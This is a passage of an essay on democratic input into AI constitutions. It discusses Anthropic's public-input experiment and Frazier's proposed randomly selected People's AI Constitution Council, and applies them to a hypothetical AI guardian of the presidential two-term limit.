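In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a roughly representative group of Americans to suggest and evaluate principles for an AI system. Anthropic removed duplicates, edited the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause in training a model it deployed. Participants could influence the text, but Anthropic decided whether to use it. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also ran experiments with public input.

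Three years later, Frazier (2026) objected in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that formal democratic oversight still had not shaped Claude's constitution.

A legislature could go much further and require developers to use a public constitution, drafted with citizens' participation, in training every frontier model that operates in the country. People would then live under AI systems whose principles came from their own political community, and they could debate those principles in public. But a public constitution wouldn't make the model easy to understand. Developers would still choose the training examples that turn a clause into behaviour and decide how well a model had to follow the text before release. Without safeguards, a majority could also write its prejudices into the constitution.

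Frazier proposes a middle course, a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, would check the submissions for gaps and risks and study how models trained on them perform.

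To sell a model under federal contracts with this condition, a company would have to train it on one of the three texts. It could decline those contracts, or offer other customers models trained on something else. Every two years a new Council could keep, amend or replace the texts. Frazier hopes that large firms and nonprofits would prefer approved models too, which would extend the Council's influence without a legal mandate.

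Random selection has some advantage over a general vote. Frazier recalls that Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, and that the effort failed because of low turnout. A hundred people with three months of training would also know far more about their subject than most voters know about a judge. But everyone else would have only the right to sign a petition and a tiny chance of being selected. The companies would supply many of the candidate texts, pick whichever of the three suited them and carry out all the training.

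Frazier designed the Council for general AI models, and it would be poorly suited to a guardian of the two-term limit. The government would presumably buy the guardian, so the contract condition would apply. But the office that vets the constitutions and the agency that signs the contract might both answer to the president. They could select, from the developers of the three approved constitutions, the one whose constitution was vaguest about term limits.

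Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving a process more power before it is good enough can bind people to a poor decision. They ask, among other things, whether participants represent the population, understand the subject and can withstand manipulation. Votes on a guardian's specification would also need limits on what they can change. The public could reasonably decide how the guardian handles doubtful evidence or how fully it explains its rulings. It should not be able to delete the two-term limit from the specification by simple majority, because that would use the training text to get around the amendment procedure.

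Delaying changes to a guardian's specification could also help. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment, a change to the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election. Changes to the specification could similarly wait until after the next presidential election, so that nobody could rewrite it for a sitting president's benefit and voters would choose rules without knowing whom they would help.

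Voting on the specification gives the public no remedy if the model fails to follow it. Even a perfect specification would not help the vice president whom a badly trained guardian had wrongly barred. If voters could not withdraw the model, a court or an independent testing body would need the power to do so.
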